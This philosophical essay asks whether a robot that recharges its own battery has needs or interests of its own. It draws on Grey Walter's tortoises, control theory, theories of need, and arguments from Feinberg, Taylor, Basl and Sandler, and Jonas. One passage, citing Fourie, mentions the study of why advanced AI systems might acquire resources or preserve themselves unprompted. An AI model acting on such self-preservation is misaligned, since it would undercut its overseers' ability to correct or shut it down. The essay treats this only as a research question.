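# Whether a robot that must recharge its battery has anything at stake

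## How a robot keeps itself charged, and what is being asked about it

Many battery-powered robots monitor their remaining charge, stop work when it runs low, travel to a dock and resume work once the battery is full. Some machines regulate their own temperature in much the same way. Animals also keep internal quantities such as blood sugar and body temperature within bounds, and an animal that cannot do so sickens and dies. This likeness raises the philosophical question of whether a robot that must recharge has a need of its own or only carries out an instruction that serves somebody else's purposes. Put in terms of stakes, the question is whether any outcome would be better or worse for the robot itself, and not only for its owner or an observer.

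### The tortoises and their hutch

William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, built two of the earliest robots meant to recharge themselves, and was demonstrating them to the press by December 1949. He called them tortoises and named them Elmer and Elsie, from "electromechanical robots, light-sensitive, with internal and external stability", where "internal stability" referred to the recharging. Walter wanted to find out how much lifelike behaviour a few richly connected parts could produce. Holland (2003) reconstructed how the machines worked from Walter's unpublished notes, old photographs and a circuit diagram in *The first biologically inspired robots*.

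Walter (1953), in *The Design of M. Speculatrix*, describes a robot with only two receptors, two "nerve cells" and two effectors. One receptor was a photocell on the steering column, which always faced the same way as the single front driving wheel. The other was a switch that closed when the shell bumped something. The effectors were a driving motor and a steering motor. The "nerve cells" were two valves (vacuum tubes, which amplify an electrical signal). Each valve worked a relay, a switch that sent current to one motor or the other.

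In the dark, the driving motor ran at half speed and the steering motor at full speed, so the tortoise looped slowly around the room while its photocell scanned the surroundings. A moderate light closed the second relay, which stopped the steering motor and ran the driving motor at full speed, so the tortoise moved toward the light. A bright light also opened the first relay, which restarted the steering motor at half speed, and the tortoise turned away. The relays responded at different brightnesses because the photocell's signal passed through the two valves in sequence. Both valves amplified the signal that reached the second relay, but only one amplified the signal that reached the first, so the first relay needed a much stronger light to operate.

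Walter put a charger and a 20-watt lamp inside a hutch. When the tortoise's battery was fresh, the lamp was bright enough to open the first relay, and the tortoise turned away at the door. As the battery ran down, the valves amplified less, until the same lamp at the same distance no longer opened the relay and the tortoise drove in without swerving. The charger then stopped it from moving until the battery was full. With the valves back at full strength, the lamp repelled the tortoise again, and it left.

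This was the intended cycle, but Holland found no record of a tortoise completing it. Photographs show Elsie steering into the lit hutch, but they cannot show whether a low battery had anything to do with it. Walter conceded that most of the tortoises, if left alone, "would perish by the wayside", some of them in front of obstacles they could not move. While the shell was touching something, the amplifier turned into an oscillator and the photocell had no effect, regardless of the battery's charge or the lamp's distance. The lamp later set fire to the hutch, and nobody fitted a charger to the replacement. *Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015), an online technical history, adds that neither a restored tortoise nor modern replicas have reproduced the supposed effect of a low battery. It also reprints a rival explanation from 1951 by K. H. Fletcher, who thought that a weak battery could not turn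 the steering motor, so the tortoise could not swerve. Popular accounts such as IEEE Spectrum's *Meet the Roomba's Ancestor* still report the return to the hutch as fact.

On either explanation, no component measured the charge itself or stored a value that counted as "low". The level at which the tortoise would go home was a by-product of the valves, the relays and the lamp, and Walter could presumably have changed that level by replacing the bulb with a different one.

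Current robots manage their charge more explicitly. Walker S2 is a humanoid factory robot from the Shenzhen company UBTECH, which announced in July 2025 that the robot can replace its own battery in three minutes without shutting down or needing human help (Lin, 2025, *Meet Walker S2*). It carries two batteries and can run on one. UBTECH states that the robot monitors its batteries in real time and chooses between swapping and charging based on its task priorities. These are the maker's own claims. In November 2025 UBTECH announced mass production and orders above 800 million yuan, although MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, describes the firm's partnerships with large technology companies as pilots and concept tests so far. Airbus, for example, agreed in 2026 to buy some of the robots for what it called an "early concept testing phase".

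### The control loop

Elsie and Walker S2 share a structure that control engineers draw as a loop. A sensor measures some quantity. The quantity that a system measures and acts to keep within bounds is its regulated variable, and for a self-charging robot that is the charge. A controller compares the measurement with a setpoint, which is a value or threshold that the controller holds for the purpose. The difference between the two is the error:

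e = r − y

Here r is the setpoint and y is the measured value. The controller turns the error into an action, the action changes the variable, and the sensor measures it again. When the action opposes the error, engineers call this negative feedback.

The direction of every link matters. W. Ross Ashby was a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), he lists six effects that the builder of a gas thermostat must get right, including whether warmth makes a capsule swell and whether a bigger flame heats it. If five are right and the sixth is reversed, the thermostat will drive the temperature away from the setting. A robot with one such fault would leave its dock when its battery was low and return when it was full.

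The charge itself obeys a simple equation:

dE/dt = intake − consumption

E is the energy in the battery, in watt-hours (Wh), and dE/dt is its rate of change. Away from the dock, intake is zero, so E falls at the rate the robot consumes energy. On the dock, intake exceeds consumption, so E rises.

Suppose a robot has a 60 Wh battery and draws a steady 20 watts, so a full charge lasts three hours. Its setpoint is 15 per cent, or 9 Wh. When the battery is half full, the sensor reads 30 Wh, the error is 9 − 30 = −21, and the controller does nothing. After two hours and 33 minutes, the reading falls to 9 Wh, the error reaches zero, and the controller sends the robot to its dock. If the dock supplies 60 watts, the battery gains a net 40 Wh per hour there.

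The robot also needs a second, higher threshold for leaving the dock. If 15 per cent governed both decisions, the robot would leave as soon as the reading passed 9 Wh, use up the added charge within a few metres and turn round again. Walter's charger avoided this by holding the tortoise until the battery was full. The charge therefore goes up and down between two values. Ashby's definition of stability allows for this, because it counts a line of behaviour as stable if it never leaves a specified region. He points out that ordinary thermostats also settle into a steady oscillation.

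Charging is harder than heating a room in one respect, though. A heater starts to reduce the error soon after it comes on, but a robot returning to its dock is still using its battery, so the corrective action increases the error until the robot docks. Whether 15 per cent was a sensible threshold therefore depends on the distance to the dock, which is not in the formula for the error.

### A setpoint can be wrong

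If the same robot sets out with 9 Wh and moves at 0.5 metres per second, it reaches a dock 300 metres away in 10 minutes, using about 3.3 Wh and arriving with about 5.7 Wh left. A dock 900 metres away is half an hour's travel and needs 10 Wh. The robot stops after 810 metres, 90 metres short, even though every part of the control loop worked as its designer intended.

A system's viability limit is the value beyond which it stops working or breaks, whatever its setpoint. For this robot, the limit is an empty battery. Someone chose the 15 per cent setpoint and could have made it 10 or 40 by editing a line of code, but no edit would let the robot drive on an empty battery. The designers influenced the limit when they picked the battery and the motors. Once the robot exists, though, the limit is a physical fact that they can measure and can also be wrong about.

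A setpoint is mistaken, in a clear sense, if it is below the energy the robot needs to get home, because the robot will then be stranded. That energy is the robot's power multiplied by the distance and divided by its speed. At 900 metres, the robot needs at least 10 Wh, or 16.7 per cent. This minimum percentage can also change while the program stays the same. If age reduces the battery's capacity to 45 Wh, then 15 per cent is only 6.75 Wh, and the robot can travel about 600 metres on its reserve instead of 810. If the original robot's electronics cut out at 3 Wh instead of zero, it can travel 540 metres on its reserve.

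Stovold, O'Keefe and Timmis (2018), in *Cognitively-inspired homeostatic architecture can balance conflicting needs in robots*, compared two controllers on a small robot in an arena a little over two metres long. One controller used a fixed charge threshold. To set it, they timed the robot as it crossed between two lamps, took 45 seconds as a cautious estimate, and worked back to a threshold of 2.0 on a scale where the robot failed at 0.1. Because real crossings vary, they then raised the threshold to 2.5, which gave the robot 54 seconds in the worst case. They chose this threshold based on an estimate of how long the robot would take to cross that particular arena, and it would have been too low in a longer one.

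So far, this shows only that a bad setpoint lets the charge fall to the level at which the robot stops. Someone could accept that without agreeing that the setpoint is bad *for the robot*, or that the robot has any interest in carrying on.

### Three things that regulate temperature

Temperature is a useful comparison because very different systems control it.

A room thermostat measures the temperature of the air and switches a heater, so the variable it regulates belongs to the room. Ashby's *Design for a Brain* reproduces a recording from a thermostatically controlled bath, in which the bath's temperature follows the setting up and down "as if it were a goal". The setting of a room thermostat is there for the occupants' comfort, and the thermostat works equally well at 15 degrees and at 22. It does have a viability limit. Ashby remarks that setting an upper bound on the temperature of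 a wrongly assembled thermostat requires considering such matters as "the melting-point of its solder". But the thermostat compares only the air temperature with the setting, and the state of its solder plays no part in that comparison.

A computer processor is different, because it regulates its own temperature. Computation produces heat. When a sensor on the chip reads close to a threshold set by the manufacturer, the processor lowers its clock speed, so it carries out fewer operations each second and gives off less heat. If the temperature keeps rising, the processor shuts down. The manufacturer sets the threshold safely below the temperature at which the chip would malfunction or be damaged, so the setpoint and the viability limit both apply to the object doing the regulating. The same is true of the recharging robot, which regulates its own charge and stops working if that charge runs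 out.

A mammal also regulates its own temperature, in more ways. When it overheats, its skin flushes, it sweats and its metabolism slows. When it is cold, it shivers, secretes adrenaline and raises its hair or fur to trap air. Nobody chose the temperature it maintains. A processor can sit unpowered in a drawer for years without damage, but a mammal's tissues must keep using fuel and shedding heat just to stay in repair.

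Physiologists call this kind of regulation homeostasis, which means keeping internal conditions within the range in which the system can continue. Ashby called the quantities that an organism must keep within physiological limits its "essential variables", and he proposed that behaviour is adaptive if it keeps them there. By his figures, the tissues starve of fuel if blood glucose drops below about 0.06 per cent. At about 0.07 per cent the adrenal glands already secrete adrenaline, which makes the liver turn glycogen into glucose, and the falling level also stimulates the appetite, so the animal eats. The body responds shortly before glucose reaches the dangerous level, just as the robot turns for home at 9 Wh rather than at zero.

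Ashby later drew a more general conclusion in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), where he identified survival with a form of stability. On his account, an organism survives a disturbance if its essential variables are still within their limits afterwards. Mathematically, this fits a robot that always reaches its dock as well as it fits a mouse that always escapes, but we can't tell from the mathematics whether survival means something more for the mouse.

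### A battery and a number called "energy"

Much of the research on self-charging robots involves no battery that could run out. *Embodied anticipation in neurocomputational cognitive architectures for robotic agents* (Montebelli, Lowe and Ziemke, 2009) describes a simulated robot in a square arena with two lights, one of which marked an invisible recharging area. The robot's energy level was a variable in the program. It fell at a constant rate and jumped back to full when the robot entered the area, and an evolutionary algorithm had shaped the controller to keep it above zero. The experimenters then held the variable constant during each run and changed its value between runs to see how the robot's behaviour changed. The robot mostly made wide loops that took in both lights when the value was low, and mostly circled one light when it was high.

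Clamping the simulated battery level is a sound way to study how an internal state shapes behaviour. The experimenters held the variable at 0.7 simply by stopping the program from changing it, whereas holding a real battery at 70 per cent while a robot drives about would require supplying as much power as the motors consume. If the variable had fallen to zero, the computer running the simulation would have carried on as before.

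The robot that Stovold and colleagues used is an in-between case. It was a physical machine with wheels and light sensors, but its "charge" was a simulated number that rose when the robot sat under the right lamp, and its "temperature" was also simulated. They did this because if the real battery had gone flat, they might have lost the record of what was happening inside the robot. The robot could therefore "fail", at 0.1, while its real battery was in good order. The experimenters chose both the threshold and the fail point. When both controllers failed within two and a half minutes on a harder version of the task, in which charging also heated the robot, the experimenters changed the rates at which the numbers rose and fell, which they could not have done with a real battery.

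The gap between setpoint and viability limit is wide and obvious in the 60 Wh robot, but in these experiments the two are only entries in a list of parameters. An argument that a recharging robot has something at stake because of the physical limit therefore needs to be about a robot with a real battery, or to explain why a number would support the argument equally well.

### Two views of the same loop

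Both sides agree on the mechanics but disagree about the words used to describe them. Fletcher, in his 1951 article, called the tortoise "hungry" and immediately explained that he meant its battery was running down. In his operating notes, which Holland prints in full, Walter compares the machine's approach to a light with the ball-cock that keeps the water level in a cistern, but a few pages earlier he calls the same machine "moderate and restrained". Ashby, who was more careful, observed that a pendulum always swings back towards its centre, and that a medieval scientist would have concluded that it *seeks* the centre. He was willing to call stable systems goal-seeking as long as the phrase carried no metaphysical implications. The open question is whether a word like "need" carries such implications when applied to a robot and its battery.

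On the control view, a robot that must recharge has nothing at stake. It only controls a variable that someone else chose, at a level that suited the work they wanted from it. It no more needs charge for its own sake than a thermostat needs a warm room, so a flat battery is a problem for whoever wanted the work done.

On the minimal-need view, a robot that regulates its own charge already has a simple form of genuine need. The robot's activity both depends on its charge and restores it, and the point at which that activity stops is a fact about the robot that no setting can change. The need may be very slight, and the view does not require that the robot feel anything when its battery runs low.

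## What it means to need something and to have something at stake

The statement that a robot needs to recharge is incomplete without the purpose of recharging. *Winter is coming*, a study of how laypeople think about needs, gives the complete form as "S needs x in order to Φ", where S is whoever or whatever has the need, x is what S needs, and Φ is the end that x serves. S is usually a person but can be a household or a company. When S is a robot and x is charge, the dispute is about what end the charge serves.

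### Instrumental and categorical need

The British philosopher David Wiggins distinguished two kinds of need in "Claims of Need" (1985). An instrumental need is what something requires to reach a given end, which can be any end, whoever's it is. A categorical need is what something requires to avoid harm. Wiggins held that nobody has to specify the end of a categorical need, because it is "fixed in virtue of the meaning of the word". Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, contrasts a match for lighting a cigarette with a toothbrush. The smoker needs the match only as long as they want to light the cigarette, whereas someone who has never thought about their teeth still needs a toothbrush.

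Wiggins also proposed a test for whether S needs X, which Colton restates in terms of possible futures. Take every realistic future open to S from now on. S needs X in order to Y if Y happens in at least one of those futures, and S has X in every one of them where Y happens:

F(Y) ≠ ∅ and F(Y) ⊆ F(X)

F(Y) is the set of realistic futures in which Y happens, and F(X) is the set in which S has X. For a categorical need, Y is "S comes to no harm".

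Suppose the owner of the robot with a 60 Wh battery that draws 20 watts wants it to work a four-hour shift. The shift takes 80 Wh, so in every future in which the robot finishes, it gets another 20 Wh from somewhere. It therefore needs another 20 Wh. If the owner shortens the shift to two hours, the need disappears, although nothing about the robot has changed. The definition also requires that Y happen in at least one future. Without that condition, if no robot could finish the shift, this one would count as needing extra charge and everything else, because there would be no futures in which it finished without them.

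Some philosophers think this test is too strict. *Needs of the mind* (2026) argues that we need something for an outcome, roughly, when it is the best fit for the job, even if other things would do. On Wiggins's test, the robot needs charge but not its dock, because someone could swap the battery, whereas on the best-fit reading it may need the dock too. Colton points out that people need seatbelts even though they might well come to no harm without them, so he adds a probabilistic definition that covers protection against danger. A robot's reserve of charge is a similar precaution, since the robot gets home from most trips with charge to spare.

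These refinements don't resolve the main difficulty, which is the meaning of "harm". In "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958), Elizabeth Anscombe, another British philosopher, wrote that to say an organism needs a certain environment is to say that it won't flourish without it. Whether you want it to flourish affects what you do about the need, but not whether the organism has it. She also wrote, however, that machinery needs oil, because running without oil is bad for it, or because it runs badly without oil. She treated these as two ways of making one point. The dispute over the recharging robot depends on the difference between them. Both sides agree that a robot with a low battery soon runs badly, but they disagree about whether that is bad *for the robot*.

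Philosophers also disagree about how low S must sink before it counts as harm. Anscombe's standard was flourishing, which some think is too high. Others have proposed a minimally decent life, or simply existing as a person. Colton's definition leaves the level open and makes a need depend on whether X would bring S's life closer to that level. All these proposals presuppose a scale on which things go better or worse for S. A robot's battery charge is measured on a different scale, so anyone applying the definition of categorical need to a robot must first show that things can go better or worse for it.

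### Charge as a condition of the mission

Engineers can design autonomous agents using only the concept of instrumental need. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, sets out a general design for agents such as self-driving cars. Each agent has a mission, made up of goals, and "operating conditions", which are internal states it must maintain to accomplish the mission. Sifakis calls these conditions "not goals, but prerequisites". For a car, they include working brakes and a charge above a certain threshold.

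In Sifakis's design, one function monitors the operating conditions. If the charge falls too low, it lists goals that would restore it, such as recharging at station A, recharging at station B or replacing the battery. Another function discards the infeasible and forbidden options, picks the most useful of the rest and passes it on for action. Consistent with this, he elsewhere gives charging the battery to 80 per cent as an example of a goal. Having enough charge is the prerequisite, and the car acquires the goal of charging when that condition is not met.

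Sifakis defines every operating condition by its contribution to the mission, which makes the car's need for energy instrumental, though some of his vocabulary suggests more. He discusses these conditions under the heading "Staying Alive", classes energy as a "survival condition" and compares the choice between charging stations with a hungry person's choice between cooking and going to a restaurant. But if the operator cancels the mission for good, under his definition the car no longer needs to keep its battery charged, whereas a hungry person who cancels all their plans still needs to eat.

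*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) uses Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, which is what must be true for a certain end to come about. A house requires bricks and beams in a certain arrangement, although nothing in a brick tends towards being a house. A bed must be stable and roughly level if people are to sleep on it. The bed's makers and users impose that end on the wood, which has a nature of its own. When a bed burns, it does so because it is wood, not because it is a bed. Similarly, one could say that a robot's battery runs down because of its chemistry, and that this is a shortage only because someone wants the robot to run.

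Fourie asks why advanced AI systems might acquire resources or preserve themselves when nobody told them to. He answers that once people impose an end on a system and put it in a particular environment, the system may require things that no designer listed. Similarly, the robot's need to stay above its viability limit doesn't necessarily belong to the robot just because no one chose the limit. A requirement can follow from the laws of physics and still be a requirement of somebody else's purpose, as when a bed has to be level.

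The control view can't rest on hypothetical necessity alone, because Aristotle applied the idea to living things as well. An oak must have roots if it is to feed itself. This requirement has the same form as the bed's, but the end has a different source. According to Aristotle, feeding and growing are part of what it is to be an oak, whereas people give the bed its purpose of supporting a sleeper. Anyone who uses his account to deny the robot a need of its own therefore relies on this distinction between natural and imposed ends.

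### Goals, desires, interests and functions

People often use "need" interchangeably with four other words, and each comes apart from it.

A goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour aims at. A floor-cleaning robot requires charge for its work whether or not it has a docking program, but recharging is a goal only for a robot that has one. A need can also exist while it is being met, as Colton and most other writers on the subject hold. When the charge is above the setpoint, the controller has nothing to correct and the robot pursues no charging goal, but the robot still needs the charge it has.

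A person can need something without wanting it. Someone breathing carbon monoxide in a closed room urgently needs fresh air but may only feel sleepy.

S has an interest in whatever is good for S, whether or not S cares about it. Bruckner (2025), in *Welfare Subjects and Autopoiesis*, gives the example of balanced gut bacteria, which are good for people who have never thought about them. Interests include more than needs. An inheritance may benefit a person who already lives well and does not need it.

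A function is what a thing or a part is there to do. An electrical fuse's function is to melt when the current is too high, but the fuse doesn't need to melt, and melting destroys it.

The grammar of a sentence can also mislead readers about who has the need. Colton mentions the employee who "needs firing". Firing him may serve the company or even justice, but the need isn't his. "The robot needs charging" could similarly mean that somebody else needs to charge the robot.

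### A car, a plant, a patient and the robot

A car needs oil to run. Bruckner reports a consensus among philosophers of well-being that this need is only instrumental. On this analysis, saying that oil changes are good for an engine means that they keep the engine fit for the job people designed it to do.

A plant needs water. For a tomato plant, the gardener's wish for tomatoes can supply the purpose that the water serves, but a wild plant that no one has ever seen will also die in a drought, and no gardener's wish can explain its need. Either the plant has a categorical need for water, or it needs water to live only in the sense that a fire needs oxygen to burn. Anscombe's remark about flourishing supports the categorical reading and does not require the plant to have desires.

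A patient under a general anaesthetic needs oxygen. She wants and pursues nothing, and a ventilator may be breathing for her. Hardly anyone would deny that she has a categorical need, so something can have one without noticing it or doing anything about it. This causes some trouble for the minimal-need view, because her need for oxygen does not depend on her regulating her own supply. A defender could reply that regulation is only one way of having a need. The case also doesn't settle whether a thing that could never be conscious can have a categorical need, since the patient will presumably wake up.

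The recharging robot has an instrumental need as clearly as the car does. People made both to do a job, but the robot, like the plant, acts to get what it needs. Whether it also has a categorical need depends on whether it can be harmed, which the definitions do not settle.

An outcome is at stake for a robot if it would be better or worse for the robot itself. This requires the robot to have a good of its own, meaning that things can go well or badly for it. If something has a categorical need, then whether it gets what it needs is at stake for it. But something can also be at stake for someone who doesn't need it, as an inheritance is for an heir who could do without it.

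### Feinberg's empty tank and Taylor's trees

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in "The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations" (1974) that mere things have no good of their own because they have no interests. He reasoned that interests must be made up of some kind of striving, whether wishes and desires, unconscious drives and aims, or even latent tendencies and natural directions of growth, and that mere things have none of these. In his view, a beautiful building may deserve great care, but its value lies in what it means to the beings who take an interest in it.

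Feinberg also noticed that "need" is ambiguous. Saying that a thing needs X may mean that it must have X to perform a function, which can be true of anything, or that going without X would harm it, which can be true only of something with interests. A car needs fuel and oil to function, but an empty tank does not harm the car in this sense. On the control view, much the same is true of a robot with a flat battery.

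Plants are an awkward case for this argument because they have latent tendencies and directions of growth. Feinberg accepted that they are more than mere things but denied that they have interests, because, he argued, desires and aims require at least rudimentary awareness. If any tendency towards an outcome is enough for having interests, a robot that heads for its dock has some claim to them, but if awareness is necessary, neither the robot nor a tree has any.

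Paul Taylor, an American environmental philosopher, agreed with Feinberg about cars but disagreed about trees. In *Respect for Nature* (1986), he described each organism as a centre of life whose activities all tend towards its survival, growth and reproduction. We can work out what benefits or damages a tree by learning how it lives, without assuming that the tree minds. Taylor recognised that some machines are also goal-directed, but people build those goals into them for their own purposes. He therefore called a machine's goals derivative and a living thing's goals original. In his view, benefiting a machine only means keeping it useful for human ends. He allowed that this might change if engineers built machines whose inner workings closely resembled a brain and nervous system, but a robot's charge sensor and docking program have no such resemblance.

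### The parity argument

The idea that organisms have goods of their own and artefacts do not is a "central dogma of environmental ethics", Basl writes in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*. Basl and Sandler argue against this idea in *The good of non-sentient entities* (2013). They start with synthetic organisms, such as bacteria that engineers design and build, which are both organisms and artefacts.

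Their argument depends on an account of where purposes come from. Flowers produce nectar, and one result is that insects visit them. Basl and Sandler hold that attracting insects is the *purpose* of nectar because of its history: nectar attracted pollinators to the ancestors of today's flowers, and natural selection preserved the trait for that reason. Philosophers call such an account etiological, meaning that it looks to the causes that brought a thing about. For plants, the argument runs as follows:

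1. A plant's parts and processes have a selection history: they exist because of what they did for the plant's ancestors.
2. If a thing's parts and processes have a selection history, the thing is goal-directed.
3. If a thing is goal-directed, it has a good of its own, and its goals determine what that good is.
4. Therefore, a plant has a good of its own.

Artefacts also have a selection history, except that people did the selecting. A wheelbarrow has two handles set about three feet apart because of what handles in that position do. The rest of the argument doesn't refer to who or what did the selecting, so if it works for the plant, it also works for the wheelbarrow and for the recharging robot, whose designers chose the battery, the charge sensor and the docking program for what they do. Basl and Sandler admit that this conclusion is counter-intuitive, but they accept it because they think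 every way of avoiding it is worse.

One way is to deny that a selection history makes a thing goal-directed. The philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who notices a break in a hose carrying chlorine, but breathes the gas and passes out before he can fix it. The break is still there because it releases gas, so an etiological account would seem to imply, absurdly, that releasing gas is its function. Basl and Sandler reply that an effect is a thing's purpose only if the thing came about because of that effect. The break persists because it releases gas, but it did not come about for that reason.

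Basl and Sandler have a harder time with a flower that forms by pure chance but is identical to an ordinary one. It has no selection history, so on their account it has no goals and no good, and drought isn't bad for it as it is for the ordinary flower. They accept this because they know of no better explanation of why drought is bad for ordinary plants. By the same reasoning, if one of two identical robots was built in a factory and the other came together by a freak accident, only the factory-built robot would have anything at stake. That is a strange result for the minimal-need view, which bases the need on what the robot does now and what would stop it. Defenders of that view can hardly rely on an argument that requires more than the machine's present workings.

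Most opponents instead deny that being goal-directed is enough for having a good of one's own. Taylor has to deny it, since he accepts that machines have goals but regards those goals as derivative. Basl and Sandler answer with the example of a child whose parents, by genetic and other means, predispose her to want to be a musician. The goal is hers even though her parents are the reason she has it. They add that a broken leg is bad for a sheepdog and alkaline soil is bad for a blueberry bush, even though people bred the dog for work and the bush for fruit.

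These examples show that something made for a use can have a good of its own, but not that a robot has one, because Taylor would say that the child, the dog and the bush have a good simply as living things. Basl and Sandler object that he must then explain why being alive matters, and that the obvious explanations fail. For example, organisms respond to changes and try to keep themselves in order, but so do computers, which speed up their fans when they get hot. Taylor could reply that, on the etiological account, a thing's history determines whether it has goals at all, as the chance flower shows. It is then hard to see why history couldn't also determine whose goals they are.

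Bruckner accepts that plants have a good and denies that engines do, so he too denies that having goals is enough to have a good. His test is instead autopoiesis, or self-production, which he understands broadly as sustaining, maintaining and renewing oneself in response to one's surroundings. A cooling system with a thermostat fails this test because it does not change its own filters or repair its own leaks. An imaginary self-driving car called Tessler passes because it plugs itself in when its charge is low, warms its battery on the way, changes its own brake fluid and drives to a service station when it needs a part it cannot replace. An ordinary recharging robot does more for itself than the cooling system but much less than Tessler.

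Feinberg rejects the same step for plants as well as artefacts, as does anyone who thinks that only a being with feelings can have a good of its own.

The argument can also be run in reverse, starting from the premise that a wheelbarrow has no good of its own. Since a wheelbarrow has a design history, one of the steps from history to goals to a good must then be false. The argument for plants uses the same two steps, so it fails too. Plants may still have a good on some other basis, such as Bruckner's. Without one, the control view succeeds in excluding the robot, but it must also say that drought is not bad for a tree or acid for a bacterium. The important division would then be between the mouse and the oak rather than between the oak and the robot, which Feinberg would accept and Taylor would not.

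Even if the parity argument succeeds, it supports the minimal-need view less than it seems to. Chairs and thermostats would also have a good of their own, so a robot's having one would not depend on its need to recharge. And because a thing's goals determine its good, a fuse's good would consist partly in melting. If engineers built a robot to transmit data until its battery died and then sink to the seabed, running out of power on schedule would not be bad for it. Running out of power would be bad for a warehouse robot only because its designers wanted it to keep working. Basl and Sandler also say that having a good of one's own does not settle whether anyone ought to care about it, so a person could accept their argument and still see nothing wrong with leaving the robot uncharged.

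### Tests for a recharging robot

A recharging robot has something at stake only if the outcome affects the robot itself. A robot with a real battery meets this condition because it stops working when the battery runs out. A room thermostat doesn't, and neither does a robot whose battery is only simulated.

There also has to be a norm, a standard by which a state or act counts as a success or failure. A stone that cools overnight has changed without failing at anything. The robot's setpoint and mission each provide such a standard. The viability limit is less straightforward, because showing that stopping is a failure takes a further argument.

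The standard must apply to the robot regardless of what anyone else wants. We can test this by changing the owner's purposes while leaving the machine alone. The need for another 20 Wh fails the test because it disappears when the owner shortens the shift. Bruckner, like Basl and Sandler, uses a more drastic version in which humans have died out. Bruckner thinks it would still be bad for the abandoned Tesslers to drive off cliffs, and Basl and Sandler find it plausible that it would be bad for cast-iron pans to be left soaking. The pan example makes such reactions hard to trust, since people who look after pans may carry their habit of concern into the imagined world. Those who think the robot has something at stake need to explain why the standard would still apply when the people are gone.

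Defenders of the minimal-need view must give a reason for saying the robot has something at stake, and that reason must also give the right answer in other cases. A reason that also applies to chairs has nothing to do with recharging, and one that excludes an anaesthetised patient is wrong, because the patient still has something at stake. The most useful comparison may be with an electric torch, which also stops working when its battery is flat. Few people would say that the torch has anything at stake, so defenders of the view have to explain why measuring its charge and going to find more would make the robot different.

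## Whether the setpoint belongs to the robot or to its designer

An engineer chose the 15 per cent threshold at which the robot with the 60 Wh battery turns for home. Supporters of the control view treat this as a main reason for denying that the robot has a need of its own. Their reasoning, the external-specification argument, runs as follows:

1. A norm is a system's own only if the system is the source of that norm.
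2. The designer, not the robot, is the source of the robot's setpoint.
3. So the setpoint is not the robot's own norm.
4. A low battery counts as a failure only by the standard of the setpoint.
5. Therefore, a low battery is a failure only by the designer's norm, and not for the robot itself.

People who use this argument usually leave out step 4, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

### Jonas's torpedo

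The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas was the first to make the argument in full, in "A Critique of Cybernetics" (1953). Some cyberneticists had claimed that certain machines are purposeful in themselves. They reasoned that a clock serves its owner's purpose but has none of its own, because its hands move towards no particular end state. A torpedo that homes in on a ship uses signals from the ship to correct its course, so they concluded that it does have a purpose of its own. By the same reasoning, so would a robot that heads for its dock.

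Jonas began with a torpedo that a human pilot steers by watching the target and adjusting the rudder. The purpose of hitting the ship is plainly the pilot's. Jonas then replaced the pilot with a receptor that picks up signals from the ship and a regulator that turns the rudder. He saw no reason to think that this device acquires the pilot's purpose by doing the pilot's job, since it is only another part of the instrument. He thought it just as odd to suppose that adding the part gives the purpose to the torpedo as a whole. In his terms, the torpedo is still "serving a purpose", as it was with the pilot, without "having purpose".

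Suppose a technician watches the battery gauge of a remote-controlled robot and drives the robot to the dock whenever the gauge shows 9 Wh. The technician wants the robot charged. If a few lines of code replace the technician, the robot charges itself, but it is hard to see how those lines could make it want anything.

The substitution is persuasive, but it doesn't prove Jonas's point without his account of what makes an organism a whole. A mouse may have a purpose even though no single neuron in it does, and the same could be true of a robot and its code. Jonas recognised this difficulty and asked whether the mechanism is a whole with "an identity or selfness" that could bear a purpose and make decisions (quoted in Froese and Ziemke 2009, *Enactive artificial intelligence*). He answered that sensing and moving are not enough, because a centre of concern has to come between them, and he traced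 this concern to metabolism.

A torpedo is also a poor model of a recharging robot. It steers towards an external target and destroys itself if it succeeds, whereas the robot regulates its own charge and keeps running if it succeeds. The torpedo pursues the ship whatever its own condition, but the robot returns to its dock at 9 Wh and not at 30, much as an animal looks for food when it is hungry. A low-battery signal might therefore seem to supply what Jonas found missing.

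### Why a "hunger" signal is not enough for enactivists

Froese and Ziemke reject this suggestion. They write as enactivists, who hold that minds arise from the activity by which living things keep themselves alive. Enactivism took its name from *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, and has drawn heavily on Jonas.

Froese and Ziemke use the example of a robot described by the Italian researcher Domenico Parisi. Its controller receives one input for hunger and another for thirst. They accept that these inputs help produce the robot's behaviour, but deny that the robot wants to drink in order to stop being thirsty, because the inputs mean hunger and thirst only to an observer. In their view, such a "value system" just makes the relation between the robot's sensors and its motors more complicated.

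Renaming a variable from "battery_low" to "hunger" changes nothing in the robot, just as renaming a neuron would change nothing in a rat. A label cannot create a need, but the robot may have had one before anyone applied the label.

The computer scientist Stan Franklin wrote that every autonomous agent, whether "a human or a thermostat", has a single overriding concern, which is what to do next. Froese and Ziemke reply that the thermostat's agenda comes from its designer, so it has a concern only in a metaphorical sense. Much like Taylor, they distinguish extrinsic goals, which are imposed on a system, from intrinsic goals, which are the system's own. Behaviour that looks goal-directed does not show which kind of goal is behind it.

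That is correct, but if behaviour can't prove that the robot's goal is intrinsic, it can't prove that the goal is extrinsic either. Froese and Ziemke therefore rely on Jonas's contrast between a machine, which exists whether or not it is running, and an organism, which has to keep going to exist. They concede in a footnote that their claim about what gives an organism a meaningful perspective does not follow by logical necessity, and they ask readers to judge it by how coherent the resulting theory is. Their requirement that a system be the source of its own norms is thus part of a theory of life and mind, and someone who doubts the theory has no independent reason to accept the requirement.

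The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo had made a similar argument in "Organismically-Inspired Robotics" (2003). He held that a loop between sensors and motors is necessary but not sufficient for purposeful behaviour, and that a robot can be said to care about what it is doing only figuratively. In "Horizons for the Enactive Mind" (2010), Di Paolo, Marieke Rohde and Hanne De Jaegher opposed giving a robot its values ready-made in a separate module. They proposed that a situation has value for a system to the extent that it affects whether a self-sustaining process, one that would otherwise break down, can continue. By this definition, a stored threshold is not a value merely because it steers behaviour. The definition also doesn't depend on who stored the threshold, so situations could have value for a system with such a process even if an engineer built it.

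### Establishing a norm and following one

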